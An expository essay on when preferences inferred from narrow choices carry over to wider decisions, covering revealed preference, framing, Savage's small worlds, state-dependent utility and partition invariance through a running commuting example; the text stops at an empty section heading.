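# Whether Preferences Inferred from Narrow Choices Hold in Wider Decisions

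## What a choice from a limited set of options can show

On a Tuesday morning Ruth can get to work by bus or by bicycle, and she takes the bus. Someone who sees this may well conclude that she prefers the bus. Economists draw similar conclusions when they estimate from purchases what households want, as do engineers when they train software on records of what users picked. The evidence is usually a choice among a few options, described in a particular way and made on one occasion. The conclusion is often applied to a larger decision, such as whether the city should build a cycle lane or how Ruth would travel if she moved house. Researchers in decision theory, economics and psychology have each studied when a preference inferred from the small choice still holds in the large one, using mostly the same terms.

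### The parts of a decision

A *preference* ranks one option above another, and it belongs to somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) stresses both points: calling the bus good does not state a preference, because it compares the bus with nothing, and "buses are better than bicycles", meant as an impersonal truth, is not any person's preference. The *option set*, which economists also call the menu, is the set of alternatives a person chooses from, and Ruth's has two.

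Ruth does not know whether it will rain. Rain and dry weather are *states*, ways the world might be that she cannot control and that matter to her decision. An *outcome* is what she ends up with, such as arriving soaked. An *act* is a rule that gives an outcome for each state, so that cycling, on this definition, amounts to "arrive fresh if it stays dry, soaked if it rains". *Probability* measures how likely she thinks each state is, and *utility* is a number for how much she values each outcome. To get the *expected utility* of an act, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of the state that produces it, and adds up the results:

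EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Thoma explains that expected utility theory requires people to prefer acts with higher expected utility.

| | Rain (0.4) | Dry (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Bicycle | 10 | 90 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 90 = 58 |

Ruth takes the bus because its expected utility is slightly higher. If she had put the chance of rain at 30%, the bicycle's expected utility would have been 66 and she would have cycled, even with the same feelings about getting wet. Her colleague Tom thinks rain is only 20% likely, but he hates damp clothes and gives the soaked ride a utility of −80. For him the bicycle's expected utility is 0.2 × (−80) + 0.8 × 90 = 56, so if he agrees with Ruth about everything else, he takes the bus too. An observer who only sees them both take the bus cannot tell that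 Ruth did so because she thinks rain is more likely and Tom because he hates getting wet. Choices between uncertain prospects depend on both beliefs and values, so anyone who wants to infer the values has to know or assume something about the beliefs.

### Revealed preference

In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that economists had stopped believing in utility as a psychological quantity but kept traces of it throughout their theory of the consumer. Without the psychology, he argued, utility could explain behaviour only circularly. He proposed to start instead from what people choose. According to Econlib, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had made the consumer better off. This approach is called *revealed preference* because it treats choices as revealing what people prefer. If Ruth picks the bus from a set that also contains the bicycle, she reveals that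 she considers the bus at least as good as the bicycle.

We can infer Ruth's preferences from her choices only if those choices are consistent from one option set to the next. The *weak axiom of revealed preference* requires that if she chooses the bus when the bicycle is available, she never chooses the bicycle and rejects the bus when both are available.

Suppose that on Wednesday a neighbour offers her a lift. Ruth finds the neighbour exhausting. She would also be embarrassed to stand at the bus stop after saying no, whereas "I need the exercise" is an excuse that anybody accepts. So she cycles:

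- from {bus, bicycle} she chooses the bus;
- from {bus, bicycle, lift} she chooses the bicycle.

That breaks the weak axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a visitor stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Neither person seems confused. The new option changed what it would mean to take one of the old ones. Economists and psychologists have since catalogued many such menu effects.

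*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) states the standard result that a person's choices from all the possible option sets satisfy the axiom exactly when they fit a single ranking, with the person always choosing the highest-ranked option available. Having choices from all the possible sets is a demanding condition. Three ways of getting to work make four sets with at least two options, and ten ways make 1,013. Ruth chose from only one set on Tuesday, so she could not have violated the axiom, which compares choices from different sets.

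### Four ways a choice can be narrow

A *frame* is how a decision is presented to a person: its options, its level of detail, its wording, and its separation from her other decisions. A preference inferred in one frame *carries over* to another if it ranks the options correctly there. Tuesday's frame was narrow in four ways, and a frame can be narrow in any one of them without the others.

Ruth had few options on Tuesday, so her choice does not show whether she would rank a tram above the bus, below the bicycle or between the two if the city opened a tram line. As the neighbour's lift showed, a third option can also change the ranking of the first two.

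The description "the bus" was too coarse. It covers both sitting with a book at ten past seven and standing wedged against the doors for forty minutes an hour later, and Ruth might well rank the bicycle between the two. Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce, under which a description of an outcome is too thin if any further circumstance would make the person like the outcome strictly better. Almost no everyday description passes. Thoma applies the test to a two-state example about whether to spend a year living on a boat, and calls the example "hopelessly underspecified" because it leaves out how much money the sailor would have. The statistician Leonard Savage called a decision problem with such omissions a small world.

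Ruth also made the choice in isolation from others. Say the fare is £3 a day. When she considers each morning separately, £3 seems little to pay to avoid one sweaty ride, so she pays it. Over 220 working days the fares come to £660, and if she had to decide for the whole year at once, she might keep the money and cycle. Making each of several choices as if the others did not exist is usually called narrow bracketing.

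The wording of the options can also affect a choice. A travel app can describe the same bus as on time nine days in ten or late one day in ten, and a passenger may react differently. The best-known evidence for this comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described by deaths instead: 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies. Only 22% took the certain option. Different students answered the two versions, so the experiment did not show any individual changing their choice. But if the groups were alike, at least half of the students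 would have answered differently had they received the other version.

### Predicting Ruth and acting for her

Suppose Ruth's employer can spend its travel money on season tickets or bicycles, and it infers her preference from what she did on Tuesday. It might use that preference to judge which of the two she would take up, trusting it as a *prediction*. It might also use it to decide which of the two it should give her for her own sake, which gives the preference *authority* over what others should do for her.

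The economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) make nearly the same distinction in *How are Preferences Revealed?*. They define revealed preferences as tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, and normative preferences as those that represent the person's actual interests. Sometimes the difference between the two is too small to matter. If a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, they think the government should respect the preference and ice cream parlours should cater to it. Samuelson hoped to infer a consumer's welfare from purchases, which would require revealed and normative preferences to match this closely in every choice.

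A ranking that predicts someone's choices may not show what is good for them. Suppose that, weather aside, cycling takes 4 units of utility from Ruth in effort on the day and gives her 6 units in better health afterwards. Beshears and colleagues use these numbers for a person who counts everything later than the present moment at half its value. On Sunday, the effort of Tuesday's ride and its benefit both lie in the future, so Ruth halves both (−2 + 3 = +1) and plans to cycle. On Tuesday morning the effort is immediate and counts in full (−4 + 3 = −1), so she takes the bus. An observer who has recorded a month of such mornings will predict the next one correctly, but would be rash to infer that the bus is better for her. Nor can the observer simply rely on Sunday's ranking, because Beshears and colleagues hold that choosing between the two rankings takes a further normative assumption. Rubinstein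 and Salant describe a more extreme, admittedly artificial case of a person who, through some fault in his "operating system", always picks whatever makes him least happy. One ranking fits all his choices and predicts them perfectly, but it puts the options in the reverse order of his well-being.

A choice can also have authority without predicting later behaviour. Suppose the employer lets Ruth try each way of travelling for a month and then asks her to pick. With both fresh in her mind, she picks the bicycle. Her choice is about as good a guide to her interests as anybody is likely to get. The employer then extends the scheme to the whole company and sends a season ticket to everyone who does not return a form. Ruth means to return the form but never does. Her considered choice was a poor forecast of how she would end up travelling, but the employer would still have done better by her if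 it had acted on that choice.

Retirement saving shows how much the form of a choice can affect what people choose. Beshears and colleagues cite four companies that changed the default for new employees. When employees had to opt in to the savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When they were enrolled unless they opted out, between 86% and 96% were members. Laibson (2010) compares four versions of the choice at a typical firm. About 40% of employees join if they have to enrol themselves, 50% if enrolling takes only a tick in a box, 70% if the firm requires everyone to answer yes or no, and 90% if it enrols them automatically. Each figure is the right one for forecasting enrolment under its own arrangement, but they cannot all be right as evidence of what is good for employees, because about half the staff would be in or out of the plan depending on the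 enrolment procedure.

### The inference, premise by premise

The reasoning that leads from Tuesday morning to a claim about Ruth in general has three premises.

1. *Choice*: in this frame, Ruth chose the bus over the bicycle.
2. *Ranking*: her choice reflected a ranking of the bus above the bicycle.
3. *Stability*: that ranking does not depend on the frame.

Therefore she also ranks the bus above the bicycle in other frames. This follows, but predicting what she will do from it requires assuming that she will act on her ranking when the time comes, and giving it authority requires assuming that the ranking represents her interests. It is easy to make these assumptions without noticing.

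*Choice* includes a claim about what Ruth turned down, even though it looks like the safest term because somebody saw it happen. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) treats the chooser's awareness of her available alternatives as part of rationality. If Ruth believed her bicycle had a flat tyre, she was choosing from fewer options than the observer thought, and she did not choose the bus over anything.

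Coarse descriptions of the options cause errors at *Ranking*. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives the files of two job candidates in a pile and picks candidate A. An observer infers a preference for A, but the person ignored the files' contents and chose A because they like the top of a pile better than the bottom. The person ranked positions, which the observer's labels didn't include. Similarly, Ruth may have ranked a seat and a book above a wet ride, which the observer summarized as "the bus above the bicycle".

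How open *Ranking* is to doubt depends on what "preference" means. Many economists use the word to mean what a person does or would choose. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends that usage against the majority of philosophers, who take preferences to be states of mind. In the economists' sense, *Ranking* is nearly true by definition, provided the observer has described the options as Ruth saw them. But the inference as a whole is no safer, because *Stability* becomes more doubtful. A record of choices alone gives no reason to expect the same choice in a new frame.

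The other kinds of narrowness mostly undermine *Stability*. When there are few options, adding a new one can reverse the old ranking, as the neighbour's lift did. When a choice is isolated, the ranking for one morning may differ from the ranking for a year of mornings. Wording challenges *Stability* most directly, since only the description changes. Tversky and Kahneman hold that rational choice requires preferences not to reverse with the frame, much as the relative heights of two mountains should not reverse when the viewer moves. Their own results are evidence that people often fail to meet this standard. Wording can also undermine *Ranking*. If Ruth's answer simply follows the phrasing of the question, she may have had no ranking until someone asked.

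Some reversals are consistent with *Stability*. If the forecast improves and Ruth cycles, her information has changed but her values have not. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) separate the option set *A* from the frame *f*. They reserve "frame" for observable features that affect a choice but are irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of names on a ballot, and they warn against applying their model where the extra information is relevant to that assessment. Distinguishing frames from relevant information requires a judgement about what Ruth has reason to care about, and her choices alone will not settle that.

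One could defend *Stability* by describing options more finely. If Ruth's preference is for a seat on the 7:10, on a damp Tuesday, with no neighbour watching, no later choice can contradict it, but it also doesn't help predict what she will do on Wednesday. Thoma points out that if an observer may split options as finely as he likes, he can explain away any apparent inconsistency, and no option need ever come up twice.

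## Savage's small worlds and the beliefs they distort

An observer who keeps splitting options more finely would have reason to stop once a description left out nothing the person cared about. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) starts from descriptions of that kind and lays down seven postulates for ranking acts. Savage proved that anyone who obeys them ranks acts by expected utility, with a single set of probabilities for the states and a single utility scale for the outcomes, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. If this result applied to Ruth, an observer who saw enough of her choices could tell how likely she thinks rain is and how much she minds getting wet, which nobody could tell from one bus ride.

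Strictly, though, the result applies to a decision nobody has ever faced. In section 5.5 of the book, Savage asked what happens to the probabilities and utilities when someone applies the theory to an ordinary decision. He found that the utilities carried over better than he expected, but the probabilities did not.

### One decision about how to live

In Savage's idealised problem, a person decides once and for all how to live. The states are complete descriptions of the world and an act is a policy for every contingency, so a chain of decisions becomes one plan. He illustrates this with a man who must decide whether to break a sixth egg, possibly rotten, into a bowl with five good ones. If a rotten egg would leave him wondering what to do about breakfast, "break it into the bowl" is not yet a complete act. Breaking it into the bowl and falling back on toast is a different act from breaking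 it into the bowl and falling back on a restaurant.

Savage describes this way of deciding with the proverb "Look before you leap", which he contrasts with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Someone who always looked before leaping would have to settle every detail of the rest of his life now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous", because no one could do anything remotely like it. No one can fully plan even a picnic or a game of chess. He still keeps the principle. He takes crossing bridges as one comes to them to mean confining attention to a world small enough that one can look before leaping. He could give no rule for choosing such a world and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads him as restricting the whole theory to small worlds.

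A small world in Savage's sense groups the states of a larger world together without leaving any out. Suppose one egg in a dozen is brown, and each egg may be good or rotten. Someone who cares only about the brown egg can work with two states. "The brown egg is rotten" describes that small world completely, but it covers 2,048 states of the world of all twelve eggs, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven.

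A small world also blurs outcomes, and this is where the problem starts. Savage imagines a man named Jones who can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. On the simplest analysis, Jones is choosing between three certain enjoyments. But the convertible is fragile, and it will make up for that only if he manages a long holiday somewhere warm. If illness in the family brings a financial emergency, he will wish he had kept the cash, and if prices rise sharply, he will be glad he bought a car. Each option is therefore a gamble on how his life will go. Savage concluded that a typical small decision has to treat such uncertain prospects as sure outcomes.

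### From the grand world to a small one

Savage made this precise by constructing the small world from the grand one. He divides the grand-world states into groups, and each group is one small-world state. He then picks a finite number of grand-world acts and treats each as a small-world outcome. A small-world act assigns one of these outcomes to each small-world state.

Suppose that Ruth might win an umbrella in a raffle tomorrow morning. She thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, and in either weather her manager is as likely to send her to a meeting across town as to leave her at her desk. The umbrella's worth to her, compared with having none, depends on both:

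| Grand-world state | Probability | Worth of the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, meeting across town | 1/4 | 5 |
| Rain, at her desk | 1/4 | 1 |
| Dry, meeting across town | 1/4 | 2 (for shade) |
| Dry, at her desk | 1/4 | 0 |

A small world that ignores the meeting has two states, rain and dry. In this small world "umbrella" is an outcome, although in the grand world it is an act with four possible results. The umbrella's average value is 3 in rain and 1 in dry weather.

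Every small-world act corresponds to exactly one grand-world act. To work out what "umbrella if it rains, otherwise nothing" gives Ruth in a grand-world state, one finds the small-world state that contains it, then the prize the act assigns there, and then what that prize is worth in the grand-world state. The results are 5, 1, 0 and 0, so the expected utility is 1.5. For "umbrella if it stays dry, otherwise nothing" they are 0, 0, 2 and 0, so the expected utility is 0.5. Savage stipulates that a person ranks small-world acts exactly as she ranks the corresponding grand-world acts, so using the small world cannot distort the ranking. Expected utility is also the same at both levels of detail (partition invariance), provided that the value of each coarse outcome in each small-world state is the average of the finer results it covers.

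What the small world can get wrong is the account of why Ruth ranks the acts as she does. Savage gives two definitions:

- A small world is a *pseudo-microcosm* if it satisfies the seven postulates when one applies them to its own states, outcomes and acts.
- It is a *microcosm* if, in addition, the probability it yields for each small-world event equals the grand-world probability of that event, and the expected utility of each small-world outcome, regarded as a grand-world act, serves as its utility in the small world.

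Every microcosm is also a pseudo-microcosm on this wording. A pseudo-microcosm that is not a microcosm is dangerous because people who used one would find their preferences perfectly consistent but infer the wrong beliefs from them.

Three of the seven postulates hold automatically in any small world built this way, including the one that requires the person to rank all the acts consistently. The other four can fail. One requires that learning the state never reverse the ranking of two outcomes. In Savage's example, someone is deciding whether to buy a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water, so "owning a racket" cannot serve as an outcome. Another postulate requires that someone who would rather stake one prize on rain than on dry weather do the same with any other prize.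 The remaining two require that the person prefer some outcome to another, and that the states divide finely enough for close comparisons of probability. Ruth's two states are too few for that, but adding the draws of a raffle supplies enough. Savage thought any small world could be enlarged into a pseudo-microcosm without overwhelming difficulty.

### What the umbrella does to the forecast

A colleague sells raffle tickets that pay out in umbrellas. Ruth turns out to be indifferent between a certain umbrella if it stays dry and a one-in-three chance of an umbrella if it rains. Both have an expected utility of 0.5:

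½ × 1 = ½ × ⅓ × 3

An observer who watches Ruth trade tickets does not know about the 3 and the 1. He assumes an umbrella is worth the same to her in any weather. On that assumption, she can be indifferent only if she thinks dry weather is a third as likely as rain, so he infers probabilities of 1/4 for dry and 3/4 for rain. He can then set the umbrella's utility at 2 in both states.

| | Ruth | The observer's account of Ruth |
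|---|---|---|
| Probability of dry, rain | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| Worth of the umbrella in dry, rain | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Expected utility of umbrella if dry | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility of umbrella if rain | 1.5 | 1.5 |

His account is right about every bet payable in umbrellas, including those he has not seen her consider. Even the utility of 2 is correct as an average. Savage found it somewhat surprising that the utilities of a pseudo-microcosm are always correct in this sense.

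The error becomes visible when the observer uses the probabilities to predict a different choice. Suppose £10 is worth the same to Ruth in any weather, and the sums are small enough that she values money in proportion to the amount. A bet that pays £10 if it stays dry is worth £5 to her, but the observer prices it at £2.50. A bet that pays £6 if it rains is worth £3 to her, but he prices it at £4.50. If she has to choose between them, she will take the £10 bet, but he will expect her to take the £6 bet.

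Savage's postulates exclude some of these failures. They rule out the tennis racket because its rank changes with the state. Ruth, however, prefers an umbrella to nothing whether it rains or not, and only the strength of her preference changes. The observer could also have found a problem by offering both umbrellas and money. She would rather stake an umbrella on rain than on dry weather but does not care which way she stakes £10, which violates the postulate about staking different prizes. But if the differences in value between all the prizes change in the same proportion from state to state, he cannot detect the problem from her choices.

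Savage derived a formula for the probability that such an observer infers. Let *g* and *h* be two small-world outcomes, with *h* the better, and let *B* be a small-world event. If *P* is the person's real probability, the inferred one is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

The fraction is the average gap between the two prizes when *B* happens, divided by the average gap overall. For rain it is 3/2, which turns a probability of a half into three quarters. An event looks more probable than the person thinks it is if the prize matters more than average when it happens, and less probable if the prize matters less.

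### The unit square

Savage's own example has infinitely many states. Each grand-world state is a point (*x*, *y*) in a unit square, and regions of equal area are equally probable. The small world ignores *y*, so each of its states is a vertical line through the square. Its outcomes are nothing and multiples of one prize *h*, whose worth at each point is a positive number *h*(*x*, *y*).

A bet in this small world gives the person some multiple *c*(*x*) of the prize on each vertical line. To find its expected utility, one first adds up the prize's worth along each line,

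H(x) = ∫ h(x, y) dy

and then adds up over the lines:

EU = ∫ c(x) H(x) dx

Now let *M* be the average worth of the prize over the whole square. Multiplying and dividing by *M* changes nothing, so

EU = M × ∫ c(x) q(x) dx, where q(x) = H(x) / M

This is also the formula for someone who thinks the prize is worth *M* everywhere and spreads probability over the lines according to *q*. The person actually spreads it evenly, so the inferred probability is correct only if *q*(*x*) equals 1 on every line, which means the prize has the same average worth on each. Savage remarks that this "will not at all typically be the case".

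Suppose the prize's worth rises steadily from 1 at the left edge to 3 at the right, so that *h* = 1 + 2*x*. Then *M* is 2 and *q*(*x*) is 1/2 + *x*. The left half of the square has probability 1/2, but an observer who treats the prize's worth as constant infers 3/8. His account fits every bet in that prize, so observing more of them will not correct him.

### A test that needs the grand world

A pseudo-microcosm is a real microcosm, Savage showed, if the expected gap between two prizes is the same whichever small-world event happens:

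E(h − g | B) = E(h − g), for every event B with positive probability

One pair of prizes is enough, provided the average gap between them is not zero. The prizes themselves need not be constant. Ruth's whole day can go better in dry weather, with or without an umbrella, as long as the umbrella adds the same amount in wet weather as in dry.

Savage was unhappy with this test, because it seemed "incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". To check it, Ruth would need to know how much the umbrella matters in each kind of weather, averaged over everything else that might happen to her. Savage took some comfort in knowing that two outcomes with truly constant worth would pass automatically. But an outcome that settles everything a person cares about is a piece of the grand world. He says a conversation with Francesco Brambilla forced this point into his "reluctant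 mind". Savage went further in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, quoted by Modica (1991) in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, where he wrote that an ultimate analysis of outcomes might seem desirable, "but probably it does not exist".

Modica responds by dropping an assumption that most theories make without comment, that an outcome is equivalent to the act that delivers it in every listed state. Someone who suspects that her list of states is incomplete, and that she may later think of others, can value the two differently. Under Modica's axioms, she values a sufficiently good outcome more than the act that supposedly guarantees it, and a sufficiently bad outcome less than the corresponding act. The less she trusts her model, the more the act's value shrinks towards a neutral point. This seems a sensible way to represent someone who knows that her world is small,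 though it would not help an observer find out which of her prizes are constant.

Savage thought a false microcosm was unlikely to mislead anyone, and offered a lottery as a case where one could be confident. The numbers drawn affect most people's lives only through the lottery's rules, so a car is worth the same to the winner whichever ticket wins it. Savage wanted the postulates mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency", and his confidence is more reasonable for that use than for an outside observer's. Ruth presumably knows that umbrellas are more useful in the rain, but an observer who has only her choices to go on does not.

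Most everyday uncertainties are more closely tied to the rest of a person's life than a lottery draw is. A bet that pays £1,000 if Ruth loses her job is probably worth more to her than one that pays the same sum, at the same odds, if she wins a promotion. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* argues more generally that if the lotteries in different small worlds are not independent, a person who obeys Savage's axioms may do best to rank them by a rule other than expected utility, such as one that takes account of a lottery's variance as well as its average. Her ranking may then make sense in her life as a whole but look like an error to anyone who sees only the odds and the prizes.

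### Dollars and yen

In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane attributed distorted beliefs to the choice of constant prize, rather than to something the small world left out, such as the meeting across town in the umbrella example. In their example, a dollar buys 100, 125 or 150 yen, depending on which of three states holds. An agent is indifferent between three bets, each paying $1 in a different state and nothing in the other two.

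If a dollar is worth the same to the agent in every state, the three states must be equally probable. But the agent could just as well receive the winnings in yen, at the rate that holds when the bet pays out. In yen, the same three bets pay 100, 125 and 150. If a yen is worth the same in every state, indifference between them requires

100 p₁ = 125 p₂ = 150 p₃

and since the three probabilities add up to 1, they are .4054, .3243 and .2703.

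| Yen to the dollar | Winnings | Probability if the dollar is constant | Probability if the yen is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 = ¥100 | .3333 | .4054 |
| 125 | $1 = ¥125 | .3333 | .3243 |
| 150 | $1 = ¥150 | .3333 | .2703 |

No further bet in either currency can show which column is right. One bet might pay ¥1,000 at the lowest exchange rate, and another ¥1,200 at the highest. In dollars they pay $10 and $8, so with equal probabilities the ¥1,000 bet is worth a quarter more. With the yen probabilities the bets are worth ¥405 and ¥324, which is the same ratio. Both columns imply the same preference between any two such bets, but they imply different expected exchange rates. The agent expects an average rate of 125 yen to the dollar if the dollar is constant, and just under 122 if the yen is constant.

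In the currency example, both accounts use the same three states, so an omitted state can't explain why their probabilities differ. They differ because dollars and yen cannot both keep a constant value while the exchange rate between them moves. Coarse states can also be harmless. If the observer had watched Ruth bet money, which by assumption was worth the same to her in any weather, he would have inferred the right probabilities from just two states. Adding the meeting to his list of states would not have helped while he still treated the umbrella's value as constant. He would have inferred probabilities of 5/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 0 for four states that Ruth thinks equally likely, and concluded that she had ruled out a dry day at her desk. Schervish and his co-authors were therefore right to treat Savage's anomaly as another case of the currency problem.

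Expected utility multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of the outcome there, and choices depend only on these products. One can therefore triple all the utilities in one state, cut that state's probability to a third, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 without changing any ranking. Ruth's raffle tickets fit probabilities of 1/10 for dry and 9/10 for rain, with the umbrella worth 5 if it is dry and 1⅔ if it rains, as well as they fit her true probabilities and utilities. Utility that varies with the state is called *state-dependent*. Savage's theorem gives a unique set of probabilities only relative to an assumption about which prizes have the same utility in every state.

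One could read the two columns as two notations for one state of mind, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are for one temperature. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* accepts that two representations can describe a person's degrees of belief very differently and still be equivalent, but denies that agreeing on all the preferences is enough to make them so. In the currency example, the difference would matter to anyone who wanted a forecast from the agent. It also matters in statistics, where people usually treat losses as plain numbers with no units. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011), in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, examine how the unit used to settle a loss affects the ranking of decisions.

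### Letting a coin decide the weather

The 1990 paper also offers a remedy that needs no constant prize. The agent compares *prize-state lotteries*, imaginary gambles in which a chance device determines both the prize and the state.

Ruth might imagine that a fair coin will decide tomorrow's weather, with heads for rain and tails for dry. She then chooses between a one-in-three chance of an umbrella if it rains and a certain umbrella if it is dry. Her beliefs about the real weather don't affect this choice, because the coin fixes the odds. If she is indifferent, an umbrella must be worth three times as much to her in rain as in dry weather. She was also indifferent between these options when the raffle tickets depended on the real weather, so the observer can infer that she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. If a one-in-six chance in real rain had been enough to make her indifferent,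 he would have inferred that she thought rain twice as likely as dry weather.

The drawback of this remedy is that nobody can offer Ruth such a gamble. She has to set aside what she believes about the weather and report what she would choose if a coin controlled it, and the observer has to assume that she values an umbrella in coin-made rain as she does in ordinary rain. Savage thought it very important to settle preferences, at least in principle, by decisions between acts and not by answers to introspective questions. Anyone who agrees with him will think the remedy gives up the main attraction of inferring beliefs from choices. Others may accept it, since the alternative is to assume without asking that the umbrella's value is constant.

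### Fewer constant prizes

Savage's proof relies on constant acts more heavily than his postulates suggest. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that it tacitly requires, for every outcome, an act that produces that outcome in every state. In the egg example, the proof needs an act that yields a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten, and the cook has to rank this impossible act alongside his real options. In the picnic example, it needs an act that provides a refreshing swim with friends even if the picnic is nowhere near water. Replacing each outcome with an equivalent sum of money would avoid these impossible acts, but Gaifman and Liu object that a theory limited to monetary outcomes has lost its main point.

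Their solution is to keep just two constant acts, one better than the other. Gaifman and Liu (2018) give the fuller version in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. One event counts as at least as probable as another if the person finds a bet on it at least as good as a bet on the other, where each bet gives the better prize if its event happens and the worse prize if it doesn't. Savage's method then turns these comparisons into numerical probabilities. Valuing any other outcome requires only an act that produces it in states where it can really happen.

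Suppose the two constant prizes are nothing, with a utility of 0, and £20, with a utility of 1. Suppose also that the man thinks the egg is 80% likely to be good, and that he is indifferent between a 20% chance of £20 and getting a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and nothing otherwise. Then 0.8 × u(omelet) = 0.2, so we can assign the omelet a utility of 0.25 without asking him to imagine making it with a rotten egg.

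The result covers only acts with finitely many possible outcomes, which Gaifman and Liu argue are all that a theory of human decisions needs. Savage had considered a similar restriction but resisted it because the same reasoning would rule out infinite sets throughout applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that his theory is a philosophical account of probability, not applied mathematics, and their argument seems stronger.

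Their result removes the need for impossible omelets but doesn't solve the umbrella problem. All the probabilities are now inferred from a single pair of prizes, so if the difference in value between those two varies with the state, every probability is distorted. An observer who used a dollar and nothing as the pair would still disagree about the probabilities with one who used a yen and nothing. Two constant prizes are much easier to find than one for every outcome, but someone still has to judge that they are constant.

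### Borrowing beliefs from another frame

How much this matters depends on how the observer uses Ruth's choices. If he wants to predict which umbrella bets she will accept, he can treat the umbrella as constant without error. He runs into difficulty when he combines a belief from one frame with values from another.

On the day Ruth put the chance of rain at 30%, cycling had an expected utility of 66 against 60 for the bus, so she would have cycled. Suppose her employer estimates her beliefs that day from the umbrella raffle. Because the umbrella is worth three times as much in rain, the employer infers that she puts the chance of rain at about 56%. Using this figure and the correct utilities of 10 for a wet ride and 90 for a dry one, the employer calculates an expected utility of 45 for cycling and buys her a bus ticket she does not want.

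The employer might instead estimate her utilities from her choices as well, keeping the umbrella as its fixed yardstick. The two errors then cancel:

| | Ruth | The employer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.30 | 0.5625 |
| Bicycle in rain, dry | 10, 90 | 5.3, 144 |
| Bus in rain, dry | 60, 60 | 32, 96 |
| Expected utility of bicycle | 66 | 66 |
| Expected utility of bus | 60 | 60 |

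Now the employer predicts correctly that she will cycle. But suppose it has seen a better forecast, which puts the chance of rain at 50%, and wants to act on her values using the new probability. The bus is better by her own utilities, 60 to 50, but the bicycle is better by the utilities in the employer's account, 75 to 64. The employer therefore sends her out on the bicycle, even though it has predicted all her choices correctly and knows more than she does about the weather.

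## Coarse and detailed descriptions of the same decision

An observer who knew Ruth's beliefs exactly would still have to decide how finely to describe what might happen to her. "Late for work" covers both arriving ten minutes after nine with an apology and arriving at ten to find the meeting over. Using "late" for both would be simpler, but it might get her ranking of the options wrong. A decision rule is *partition invariant* if it gives the same ranking however finely the possibilities are divided. Expected utility has this property, but only under a condition that is easy to break by accident. Risk-weighted expected utility, a prominent rival, lacks it, so a person who follows that rule can reverse their choice when the same possibilities are described in more detail.

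### Averages that belong to an act

Suppose Ruth values arriving on time at 80, arriving ten minutes late at 50, and arriving an hour late at 0. The bus is often late but rarely by much. The bicycle usually gets her there on time, but a puncture makes her an hour late.

| | On time (80) | Ten minutes late (50) | An hour late (0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 69.5 |
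| Bicycle | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 66 |

The observer can shorten the description by merging the two late columns and giving "late" the average value of the outcomes it combines. A late bus is ten minutes late nine times in ten, so being late by bus is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45. The bus then scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 45 = 69.5, as before. A late bicycle is ten minutes late one time in five, so being late by bicycle is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10, and the bicycle again scores 66.

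This works for any merger. Let *a* be an act, *O* a coarse outcome, and *o* any of the finer outcomes inside it. The value of the coarse outcome under that act is

u(O, a) = Σ p(o | O, a) × u(o)

Since p(O | a) × p(o | O, a) = p(o | a), it follows that

Σ p(O | a) × u(O, a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

The left side is the act's expected utility under the short description, and the right side is its expected utility under the long one. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a version of decision theory on averages of this kind in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

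The average must be right for each act separately. Suppose the observer gives "late" a single value of 30, whichever way Ruth travels. The bus now scores 65 and the bicycle 70, so he wrongly concludes that she prefers the bicycle. Any single value below 80 would lead to the same mistake, because the bicycle is late less often. A travel app that recorded only whether its users were on time would have this problem however many journeys it recorded.

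Expected utility theory also has to be in a suitable form, and Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, cite James Joyce for one that is partition invariant. Joyce has objected that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, does not apply to the small-world decisions people actually face. Each state in Lewis's theory specifies how everything the person cares about depends on what she does, and nobody can list such states. Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, tries to make the theory usable in small worlds by treating these states as hypotheses about causal models.

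### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

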